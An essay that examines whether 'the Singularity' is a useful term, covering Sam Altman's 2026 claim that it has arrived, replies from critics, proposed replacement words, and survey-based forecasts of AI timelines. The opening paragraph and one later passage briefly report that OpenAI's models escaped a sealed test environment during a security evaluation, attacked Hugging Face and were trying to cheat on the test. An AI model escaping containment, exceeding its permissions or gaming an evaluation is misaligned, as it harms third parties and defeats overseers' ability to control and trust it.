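On 25 July 2026, Altman went further than he had in his essay. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast Relentless. "This is the moment." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment during a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Musk replied to a post about this and other advances with "We are in the Singularity".

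People interpreted Altman's seven words differently. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses humans, while the ABC News article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) describes it as the point at which AI can improve itself. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, had two requirements, that AI escape human control and that it set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. He thought the models that attacked Hugging Face failed the second requirement, because they were trying to finish a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

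### Two replies

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman six days later, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They say the term "has a precise meaning", which they credit to Vinge's 1993 essay: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself so rapidly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. Vinge discussed all of those things, but Riemer and Peter have combined them into a tidier definition than his own, which was about the point where our models fail.

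They then argue that today's systems meet neither half of it. A language model's weights, the internal settings that determine its output, stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make a smarter model, a company needs another training run, with new data, enormous amounts of energy and tens of thousands of chips. Riemer and Peter accept that AI now writes code and generates training data for its successors, but they argue that it always does so within a process that people started.

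They give the frozen weights too much importance. Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, and a machine can do that without changing itself. If a model with fixed weights could plan and run the training of a more capable model, which then did the same, the result would be the intelligence explosion Good described. Their remark about who starts the process is much more relevant, because it raises the question of how much of the work people still do.

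Riemer and Peter also reject the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence. They argue that human thought comes from having a body, needs and a life to lead, and that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". Machines already do some tasks far better than people and fail at others that a child can manage. If Riemer and Peter are right, nobody can rank a machine above or below humanity in general. But the concept of superintelligence doesn't depend on a single ladder, because one can compare machines with the best humans in one field at a time.

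In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, complains that neither Altman nor Musk has said what he means by the term, and calls Altman's 2025 essay "self-contradictory". He therefore tries several definitions. He says technology has not escaped human control, because people could still switch it off, and humans clearly have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects them to. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, he uses ten achievements from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, current systems could manage no more than two.

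Marcus applied the word-banning test almost unintentionally, and it helped his argument. His weakest evidence is that large employers have gone back to hiring. The Wall Street Journal, which he quotes, reported that some executives attribute this to AI's cost and limitations, which is evidence against the idea that AI can already do everybody's work. But it has little bearing on an intelligence explosion, which could be well under way inside a few AI companies while other employers hired as usual.

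### The claim in other words

The announcement can first be read as a claim about accelerating change, that technology has begun to improve faster than before. The research group Epoch AI combines each AI system's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. By its figures, the best score has risen steadily since September 2024, at about 14 points a year.

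As with chess ratings, a straight line on this index could represent exponential growth in something else. But if progress had sped up again, the line should have become steeper. It became steeper once, in 2024, and the graph shows nothing distinctive in January or July 2026. Dating the Singularity from a change of pace would therefore put its start two years before Musk and Altman announced it.

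METR's measurements are more dramatic. It estimates a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. In January 2026 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. At the older rate they would grow less than fourfold in a year, and at the newer rate seventeenfold. In June, Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, put the doubling time at roughly four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year.

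The doubling time may now settle at its new value, or it may keep falling, as hyperbolic growth requires. METR can't yet tell which, because it is running out of tasks that are long enough. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The reliable measurements therefore end just before the months in which Altman says the Singularity arrived.

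If the announcement is a claim about prediction, it means that people can no longer foresee what is coming. The steady trend in Epoch's scores is evidence against this. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Adding 14 points a year for thirteen months gives about 165, close to the 167 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored in September 2026.

Nobody could have used the ruler to foresee the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers who ran the evaluation did not expect it. This does not support Vinge's claim, because people have always failed to foresee what determined human burglars will do. Surprises would support the claim only if they came from minds that people cannot follow even afterwards, and newspaper readers understood the explanation that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a test.

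In the third sense, the announcement would mean that AI now does enough of the work of improving AI to drive its own progress. The most direct figures come from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development.

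These two findings are consistent. If the work that Claude leads took no time and the remaining 74% took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the time, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. So we would not expect a doubling at 26%, whether or not an explosion is coming. The lack of a doubling is still evidence against the claim that an explosion is already well under way. The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so it could pass half quite soon, though the easiest work to hand over has presumably gone first.

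If the announcement means that a superintelligence already exists, it is false by Marcus's count. In his essay, Altman wrote only that humanity was "close to building" one.

### Which disputes are left?

Altman and the Sydney experts, Riemer and Peter, mostly agree about how AI is used to build AI today, but they disagree about whether to call it self-improvement. In his essay, Altman says that using AI to help build AI "isn't the same thing" as an AI system rewriting its own code without help. Riemer and Peter say that AI helps to build AI but that people start and run the process. Altman calls this larval self-improvement, while Riemer and Peter decline to call it self-improvement.

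Altman and Kurzweil are also much closer than they seem. Altman dates the Singularity to 2026 and Kurzweil to 2045, and though they may well disagree about how soon particular machines will arrive, most of that gap comes from what each man calls the Singularity. Both describe a smooth exponential along which people slowly merge with their machines, and Altman gives the name to a stretch of the curve that Kurzweil would regard as the approach. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual transformation with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version, but Kurzweil wrote that there would be no rupture.

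It is harder to say whether Altman and Musk agree, although they have used almost the same sentence. Musk has described the Singularity both as a point of no return and as a process in its earliest stages, while Altman has said it "happens bit by bit". Like Yudkowsky's futurists, they could easily be agreeing on the words without agreeing on what they mean.

Marcus and Altman have a real disagreement, which can be stated without the word "singularity". Altman says that superintelligence is close, and Marcus says that it most likely won't come this decade, so by 2030 one of them will look wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with Altman about something more important, and would still disagree if the two of them accepted the same dates and definitions. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he objects that Altman is trying to persuade people that everything will be fine when "very clearly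 the default is for everything to be not fine".

Kurzweil's disagreement with Vinge and Good would also remain without the word "singularity". Kurzweil expects machines to match people in 2029, and he extends his curve for another sixteen years, to 2045. Good's argument implies that the curve should turn sharply upwards somewhere in that period, once machines are designing the machines. Vinge would say that nobody in 2026 can justify drawing the curve through those years. The three disagree mainly about what happens after 2029, since they have little to argue about before then except the date.

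## What other reasons are there for dropping the word, and have its replacements done better?

People were asking for a better name than "the Singularity" sixteen years before Dvorsky did. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Peter McCluskey credited the word with jolting people out of the assumption that the future will continue in a straight line, so that they expect something more like an S-curve, with a steep stretch in the middle. But he thought its mathematical associations led people with apocalyptic tendencies to go further and expect a square wave, which jumps instantly from its lowest value to its highest. He hoped it was not too late to rename the idea and suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension".

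Vinge agreed that the word's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He had wanted its sense in general relativity, a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over. McCluskey proposed "the transcendence" as a remedy for apocalyptic thinking. Vinge liked this term, which doesn't suggest infinity, but noted that it sometimes has religious associations.

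### Bad mathematics and bad physics

A few enthusiasts did mean something close to infinity. Tim Tyler, a critic of the term, quotes one of them in *Against The Singularity*. The enthusiast assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that AI systems take over the work. Each doubling would then take half as long as the one before, and the infinite series would be over in four years. Tyler objects that research also needs experiments, and that robots are not getting twice as good every two years.

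In another essay, *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tyler says "singularity" would be an appropriate name if growth ever approached infinity on a particular date. But like Sandberg, he finds that hardly any futurists defend that idea, so the word best fits the version of the Singularity with the fewest supporters.

Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, argued in his blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004) that the word is wrong for people who know the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. His example of a Vingean singularity is the origin of language. Our ancestors before speech could not have understood poetry, yet nobody could point to the exact moment when a language fit for Shakespeare appeared. Templeton wanted a name that suggested a blind corner, which you can't see around until you reach it, but he admitted that a blind corner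 doesn't convey acceleration.

One reader, Brian Atkins, replied that Templeton was assuming a slow Singularity. If a machine improved itself fast enough, he argued, people could look back and say that everything changed during "75.8 hours in 2018". Whether people can date the change depends on how fast it happens, so those who disagree about the speed will also disagree about whether the name fits.

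Other readers suggested replacements, but each had a flaw. The novelist Damien Broderick offered "the Spike", the title of his 1997 book, because a graph of accelerating progress looks like one, but the spikes on most graphs come down again. Brian Hurt preferred "technological phase change", by analogy with melting ice. This term conveys that the rules change without implying that anything becomes infinite. It also allows for a gradual transition, since one part of a block of ice can melt while the rest stays frozen. But it suggests less ignorance about the future than Vinge had in mind, since physicists know exactly when ice melts and how water behaves afterwards. "Tipping point" and "the Emergence" could each describe almost any large change.

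None of these names caught on. Neither did "Concept Horizon", which Alexander Chislenko had suggested in 1998 because a horizon implies an observer and moves when the observer does.

Tyler would rather use a word that historians already have. They speak of the agricultural, industrial and information revolutions, so he thinks they will probably call the next one an intelligence revolution. This is sensible, although "revolution" is also borrowed from science. Astronomers used it for the planets' circling back to where they started, and political writers later used it for changes that nobody expected to reverse. The drawback of "intelligence revolution" is that it groups the event with changes that people could understand once somebody explained them, and Vinge thought this one would be different.

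Tyler also objects to the idea that our models of the future will break down. He says that if your model breaks, the problem is with your model, and nothing need have happened in the world. That is true of a bad model, but a good model can also fail because the world has changed. Someone who forecast the demand for horses in 1900 from the growth of cities had a good model, which stopped working at a particular time, when people started buying cars.

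He is more persuasive when he argues that no single date can mark the limit of prediction, since some things are unpredictable a few seconds ahead and others are predictable for billions of years. This objection applies to "prediction horizon" as well as "the Singularity". Anyone who uses either term for a limit on forecasting needs to say what they are forecasting, because the arrival of a superintelligence might make wages unpredictable without affecting predictions of eclipses.

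The physicist James Clerk Maxwell once used the term in a similar way to futurists, which weakens the complaint that they have misused a term from physics. Transpolitica quotes an 1873 essay in which he wrote about "singular points", where an influence too small to measure has enormous results. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Maxwell wrote that prediction becomes impossible at such a point.

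Nothing in Maxwell's examples becomes infinite. But he was writing about many small turning points, where prediction fails because the causes are tiny. Vinge thought prediction would fail because the minds involved would be greater than ours. Someone who followed Maxwell's usage would apply the word to an assassination as readily as to a superintelligence.

### The Rapture of the Nerds

In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that surpass people, Bostrom (2014) gave up the word within a few pages. He wrote that people had used it in many different senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". (Millenarians expect a coming age of perfect happiness.) Most of these meanings and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence instead.

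Giving up the word also made it easier for Bostrom to set aside a weak argument. He reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each transition made growth between 140 and 250 times as fast, and another of that size would reduce the doubling time to a week or two. Bostrom puts little weight on the pattern, and says the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rely on fitting curves to past growth. A reader who distrusts such curves can therefore still accept the rest of the book. If he had called his subject the Singularity, many readers would have expected him to defend the curves.

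Reviewers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the word back. Pacific Standard titled its review *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, and *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) calls "the singularity" the book's back story. Pacific Standard's reviewer also found that Bostrom's analysis occasionally took on a "theological cast". Bostrom asks whether superintelligence will arrive slowly or quickly, and whether one machine or many will hold power. To the reviewer, these questions resembled disputes over whether the Rapture, when Christ is supposed to carry believers up to heaven, will come before or after a period of great suffering.

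Critics have made the same comparison even when people use the replacement terms. Rao (2021), in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) an "eschatological leap of faith", meaning one about the end of the world. He accuses its believers of defending modest claims about particular abilities and then trusting that these will add up to something much grander. Whether or not he is right, changing the name would not answer his criticism.

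The best-known version of the religious objection is the phrase "the Rapture of the Nerds". The blog post *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023) traces it to the title of a novel by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow, but Vinge was already warning people about the phrase in 2010, two years before the novel appeared. He compared one of his own routes to superhuman intelligence with animism, and added that there are "religious analogies in all directions", mainly because technology now touches the deepest questions about the mind.

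This is partly right. Religions have had thousands of years to develop ideas about death, immortality and minds greater than ours, so almost any claim on these subjects will resemble a religious one. That explains the resemblance, but it doesn't show that enthusiasts hold their beliefs for good reasons.

In 1998 Vinge suspected that he had taken up the subject in the hope that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs", and he thought a researcher who denied such a bias was deceiving himself. When Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and practically inevitable, Vinge felt a strong urge to agree, but he pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies have combined those two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that sometimes both claims are true, and advised people to watch what actually happened.

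Max More worried about how believers in the Singularity behave. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) discusses whether the idea could turn into a belief in a "Future Rapture". More had met a distressing number of people who hoped to live for centuries but apparently didn't exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. He called people who treat the Singularity like this "Passive Singularitarians". He thought the danger was greatest when people imagined the Singularity as happening at one moment, and as the inevitable result of other people's work.

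Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity, but he suggested that people might have a longing for salvation so that they could anticipate the Singularity. Perhaps, he said, irrational belief systems had hijacked the Singularity rather than the reverse. This is a poor reply, since followers of any prophecy could say the same. A better reply is that More's warning applies to a belief about the future, whatever people call it. Someone who expects "AGI by 2029" to cure ageing could just as easily use that belief as an excuse not to exercise.

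The suggestion that the Singularity must be wonderful is easier to remove. In a 2004 article that Transpolitica quotes, the novelist David Brin wrote about positive and negative singularities. In a positive one, ordinary people can voluntarily take part in spectacular advances. In a negative one, technology advances just as spectacularly, but in ways that people today would find loathsome.

### One name for several claims

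The objection that the word combines separate claims goes back at least to Bostrom's 1998 comment. In 2002, More returned to it when he gave Kurzweil three definitions. One was the prediction horizon, and another was a takeover by superintelligent AI that leaves humans with no guaranteed place. He preferred the third, a surge, meaning a historically brief transition in which people become posthuman, perhaps in stages and at different times. He thought it fairly likely, for instance, that people would live very long lives before they achieved superintelligence.

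In August 2025 More published an essay called "The Non-Singular Singularity" in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. He has also asked, as quoted by one of his readers, "whether we can do anything to maintain AC but avoid IE and a PH". The abbreviations presumably stand for accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. This question is hard to ask for people who have only the word "Singularity". They can say that they are for or against it, but not that they want faster medical research without machines that redesign themselves.

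A disagreement among More's readers shows another advantage of separating the claims. One reader argued that technological change is not accelerating, because American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 (about 2.1% a year) but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020 (about 1.7% a year). If we were approaching the Singularity, the reader wrote, we would see the opposite. The reply was that the figures do count against a smooth exponential, but that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend. Because accelerating change and an intelligence explosion are both called the Singularity, the reader treated slow productivity growth as evidence against both. It is evidence against accelerating change up to now, but much weaker evidence against a later intelligence explosion.

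Yudkowsky gave up on the word in the introduction to his website. He writes that the term had a much narrower meaning when he helped found his institute and has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", so he tells visitors to forget it. He then says, without using the word, that technology will soon be able to produce minds smarter than ours, though the same page still offers a "5-Minute Singularity Intro" further down.

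### The case for keeping it

Transpolitica's author, David Wood, admits that people use "the Singularity" in confusing ways, but thinks it may be the most important concept in human history. He would rather repair the term than abandon it. After giving his own four-part definition, he explains which popular meanings to reject. Singularity University, for example, uses the word for the kind of disruption that digital photography caused when it overtook film. Others use it for the moment when an AI becomes self-aware, but Wood says that the risks come from what a machine can do, whether or not it has feelings.

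Wood keeps the word deliberately. When Transpolitica launched a political project for the 2020s, it moved "transhumanist" into the background because the word provoked hostile reactions. "The Singularity" provokes them too, so he must think it is useful in a way that other terms aren't.

His definition is clear, but it combines several claims, and he says all four parts are important. A transformation that took longer than the decade he allows would apparently not be the Singularity, although people might care very little about the difference.

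Thorstad, who argues against the singularity hypothesis, uses a shorter definition: a singularity is a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. This doesn't mention infinity, paradise or the limits of prediction, and readers can tell exactly what he doubts. Defining the word in one sentence avoids most of the confusion, though it can return if someone quotes the conclusion without the definition.

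The 2023 blog post argues instead that we need a name for the idea Ulam attributed to von Neumann, that technology improves technology in shorter and shorter cycles until even the near future becomes unpredictable. This doesn't require a superhuman machine. According to the post, "the Singularity" used to mean this but came to mean a future in which people upload their minds into pleasant simulations, leaving the original idea without a name. Its author uses the tag "Whitewater world" instead, but doesn't much like it and asks readers for something better.

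This exaggerates how far the new meaning has replaced the old one. Neither philosophers such as Thorstad nor newspapers use the word to mean uploading. But the post does identify a gap in the vocabulary. "Superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" both imply very capable minds, and "accelerating change" doesn't imply anything about prediction. Someone who thinks ordinary technology is making it impossible to plan ten years ahead needs a whole sentence to say so, though that may not be much of a problem.

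A term can also recover from a bad reputation. Bostrom recalls that after a wave of disappointing products in the 1980s, "AI" became an unwanted label even among academics and their funders. Researchers kept working on the same problems, and the label recovered when their systems began to succeed. "The Singularity" might become respectable in the same way if machines transform the world. If they don't, its replacements will probably come to sound just as foolish.

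Avoiding an embarrassing word can also lead people to avoid its subject. Nils Nilsson, one of the older researchers in the field, complained that concern for respectability had had a "stultifying effect" on some of his colleagues. He thought they concentrated on building aids to human thought and neglected the original aim of mechanising human-level intelligence. Bostrom, however, dropped "singularity" and still wrote a whole book about the most radical idea associated with it.

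The simplest argument for keeping the word is that people already know it. Steve, who read Templeton's post in 2006, thought people just needed a pronounceable label that wasn't already taken, and could learn what it meant. As an Esperanto speaker, he sympathised with anyone "tilting at linguistic windmills". Vinge's essay, Kurzweil's books and decades of replies to both use the word, so students who read them will have to learn it even if writers stop using it.

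### How the replacements have fared

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the most prominent organisation to have dropped the word, and it did so because of a sale. In December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. MIRI (2013) explained the following month that it chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" after market research. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They also warned that its work might change, so the name should be very general.

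Some supporters welcomed the name change for reasons closer to Dvorsky's. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a discussion on the forum Less Wrong, one wrote that "Singularity" had pretty much lost its meaning and gave newcomers strange first impressions. MIRI's statement did not go that far. It said staff and supporters had positive associations with the old name.

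The institute kept its mission of ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. It could describe this mission without the old word, so the word had not been essential to its work. But "machine intelligence research" names a field, and the institute never had to find another name for the event. The university kept the word "Singularity" and, by Wood's account, uses it for something much less dramatic.

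"Intelligence explosion" is a better name than "the Singularity" for what Good described, because it identifies what is growing and suggests that the growth feeds on itself. Tyler, who prefers the term, points out that explosions also start gradually and eventually end. If a chain reaction doubles at every step, 99.9% of it happens in the last ten steps, and then it runs out of fuel. The metaphor therefore allows for growth that seems sudden but is finite.

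People still mean different things by "intelligence explosion." Tyler thinks it has long been under way, because computers already write most machine code and help to design other computers. Bostrom treats it as something that might happen in the future. Economists have since divided it into several types, according to how much of the work machines do. These differences are easier to sort out than those over "singularity," because people can at least discuss how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI.

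"Superintelligence" is clearer still about its subject, since it refers to a kind of mind and leaves open when such a mind might appear or how fast things would change afterwards. But it is hard to decide when a machine qualifies. Tyler argues, much as Riemer and Peter do, that there is no single level of human intelligence for machines to pass, so he expects machines to overtake people gradually. If so, careful observers could disagree for years about whether a superintelligence existed.

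AGI is no easier to recognise. A test score could settle whether a machine qualifies if the term means matching people on a demanding test, but not if it means doing people's jobs. Marcus sets a higher standard, AGI that is "as good or better than the best human", so he could reject a machine that other people had already accepted as AGI.

The surveys Bostrom cites reduced this problem with questions about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That ability is still hard to measure, but people know what to look for. Even so, some experts whose interviews he read thought the idea of a human level was ill-defined or misleading.

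"AGI" cannot replace "the Singularity" either. People usually think of the Singularity as a step beyond AGI, as Marcus says of Good's version, so someone who used one name for both could not ask how long that step will take.

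## Has the future come into focus since 2014?

When Dvorsky proposed retiring "the Singularity", he thought the future was slowly coming into focus. Twelve years later, forecasters know much more about how fast AI systems improve. They still disagree by decades about when machines will match people, and they know little more about the world that would follow.

The future is in focus if forecasts are precise, if they come true, and if well-informed people roughly agree on them. A forecast can pass one of these tests and fail another. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were precise, but most were wrong. Someone who predicts a cure for baldness "before 2300" will probably be right, but the prediction is too vague to help anyone plan.

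### What machines can do

Most people who have forecast AI's abilities since 2024 have underestimated them. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. In a survey that ended on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). One system had already scored 53% by the end of 2025, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares his and others' forecasts with 18 months of results.

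In spring 2026 the panel forecast what METR's time horizon would be by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the increase the panel expected by the end of the year had therefore happened before the survey closed.

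Forecasters did worst on mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd says that when AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, their median guess was that AI would first solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports another survey, from 2025, in which a quarter of experts put the chance of a solution by 2040 at 81% or more and another quarter put it at 30% or less. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the problems, though mathematicians could take several years to validate the result. Even Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

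Todd blames two mistakes for his early errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise by equal amounts, so that a score that had gone from 2% to 4% would next reach 6%. If progress is doubling the score, the next values are 8% and 16%, though this pattern holds only near the bottom of the scale because no score can pass 100%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts became more accurate.

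Some enthusiasts expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over programming in 2027, then AI research, and become superintelligent later that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. Like Kurzweil, they were assessing their own predictions, but they judged themselves much less favorably. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

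Individual predictions have missed by more. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked only one correct. That one said AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was among the misses. But the site picks the most publicized predictions, and five is a tiny sample. Todd thinks AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic on the whole, and that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen.

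Over a year or two, outcomes have mostly fallen between the superforecasters' predictions and the companies'. Dvorsky's premise holds up best over this short range. In 2014 Naam could describe AI as a collection of specialised systems, and no one had measurements of general ability over time. Several groups now publish such measurements, and since 2024 people who simply extrapolated the trends have predicted better than most experts.

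### When machines will match people

In the surveys that Bostrom cited in *Superintelligence*, the combined median estimate was a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040 that machines could do most human jobs. AI Impacts has since asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2061. That date moved to about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024.

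AI Impacts published the latest of these surveys in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, points out that the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop came from the passage of time, and the other 19 came from researchers changing their minds.

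A forecast can move earlier without becoming more precise. In the surveys Bostrom cited, the date given a 10% chance came 18 years before the date given a 50% chance. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the gap was 20 years, from 2027 to 2047. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that researchers had become more certain.

The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the 50% date was 2098. The 50% date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply was 2042. The choice of question therefore changed the date by 56 years, about three times as much as eight years of AI progress did. A gap that large makes little sense, because every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job. AI Impacts doesn't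 know why the answers differ so much, though the definitions and wording may explain part of the gap.

Turning the answers into one date also takes judgement. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers' curves reach 50% in 2030, 2040 and 2100. The median of these years is 2040, but the average is about 2057.

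The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less, and this could make the forecast dates later. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. That could be because company researchers see the newest systems first, or because people who expect explosive growth are keener to work at those companies.

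The Forecasting Research Institute used a different threshold in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked panelists for the probability that most of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

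The 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive this century, but there is a 20% chance that it won't. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That happens between 2050 and 2065, so the panel's overall 50% date is somewhere in the late 2050s.

### A date that keeps moving

A forecaster with a good method can still get the date badly wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then projected when companies would have that much. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that she was right about what would drive progress, but her date now looks about twenty years too late.

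A calculation like Cotra's is very sensitive to the growth rate. If AGI needs a million times as much effective computing as companies have today, they will reach that amount in about twelve and a half years if they triple their computing every year, but in six if they increase it tenfold every year. Nobody can yet be sure that Cotra's date was wrong, since the 2050s haven't arrived. Critics call it too late because it is later than most current forecasts, which could also be wrong.

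The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. *AI 2027* is named for the year its authors thought most likely, though their median estimate was later. At the end of 2025 the project pushed its forecasts back. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said "around 2030", and its new model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

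By April the forecast dates were getting earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning software so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because measured progress had been faster than he expected. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

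In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that it was unclear what length of task an automated coder would need to handle, or whether any finite length would be enough. They had begun to use other evidence, including how much AI was speeding up software engineers' work.

Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher"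 will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat less than half. He also complains that many people changed their forecasts in response to METR even though the companies had been reporting the same thing for months.

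| When | Who | What machines must do | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Researchers in the surveys Bostrom cited | Most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| December 2024 | Researchers in AI Impacts' survey | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| December 2024 | Researchers in AI Impacts' survey | Make every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |
| April–May 2026 | Experts on the LEAP panel | Outperform 90% of professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
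| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |

Some of these dates are far apart because the thresholds differ. But Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Apart from the limit on cost, this is at least as demanding as the LEAP definition of AGI. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP experts' figures imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039. The experts answered six months before METR's report and might give earlier dates now, but the gap is large enough to show that the two groups really disagree about the future.

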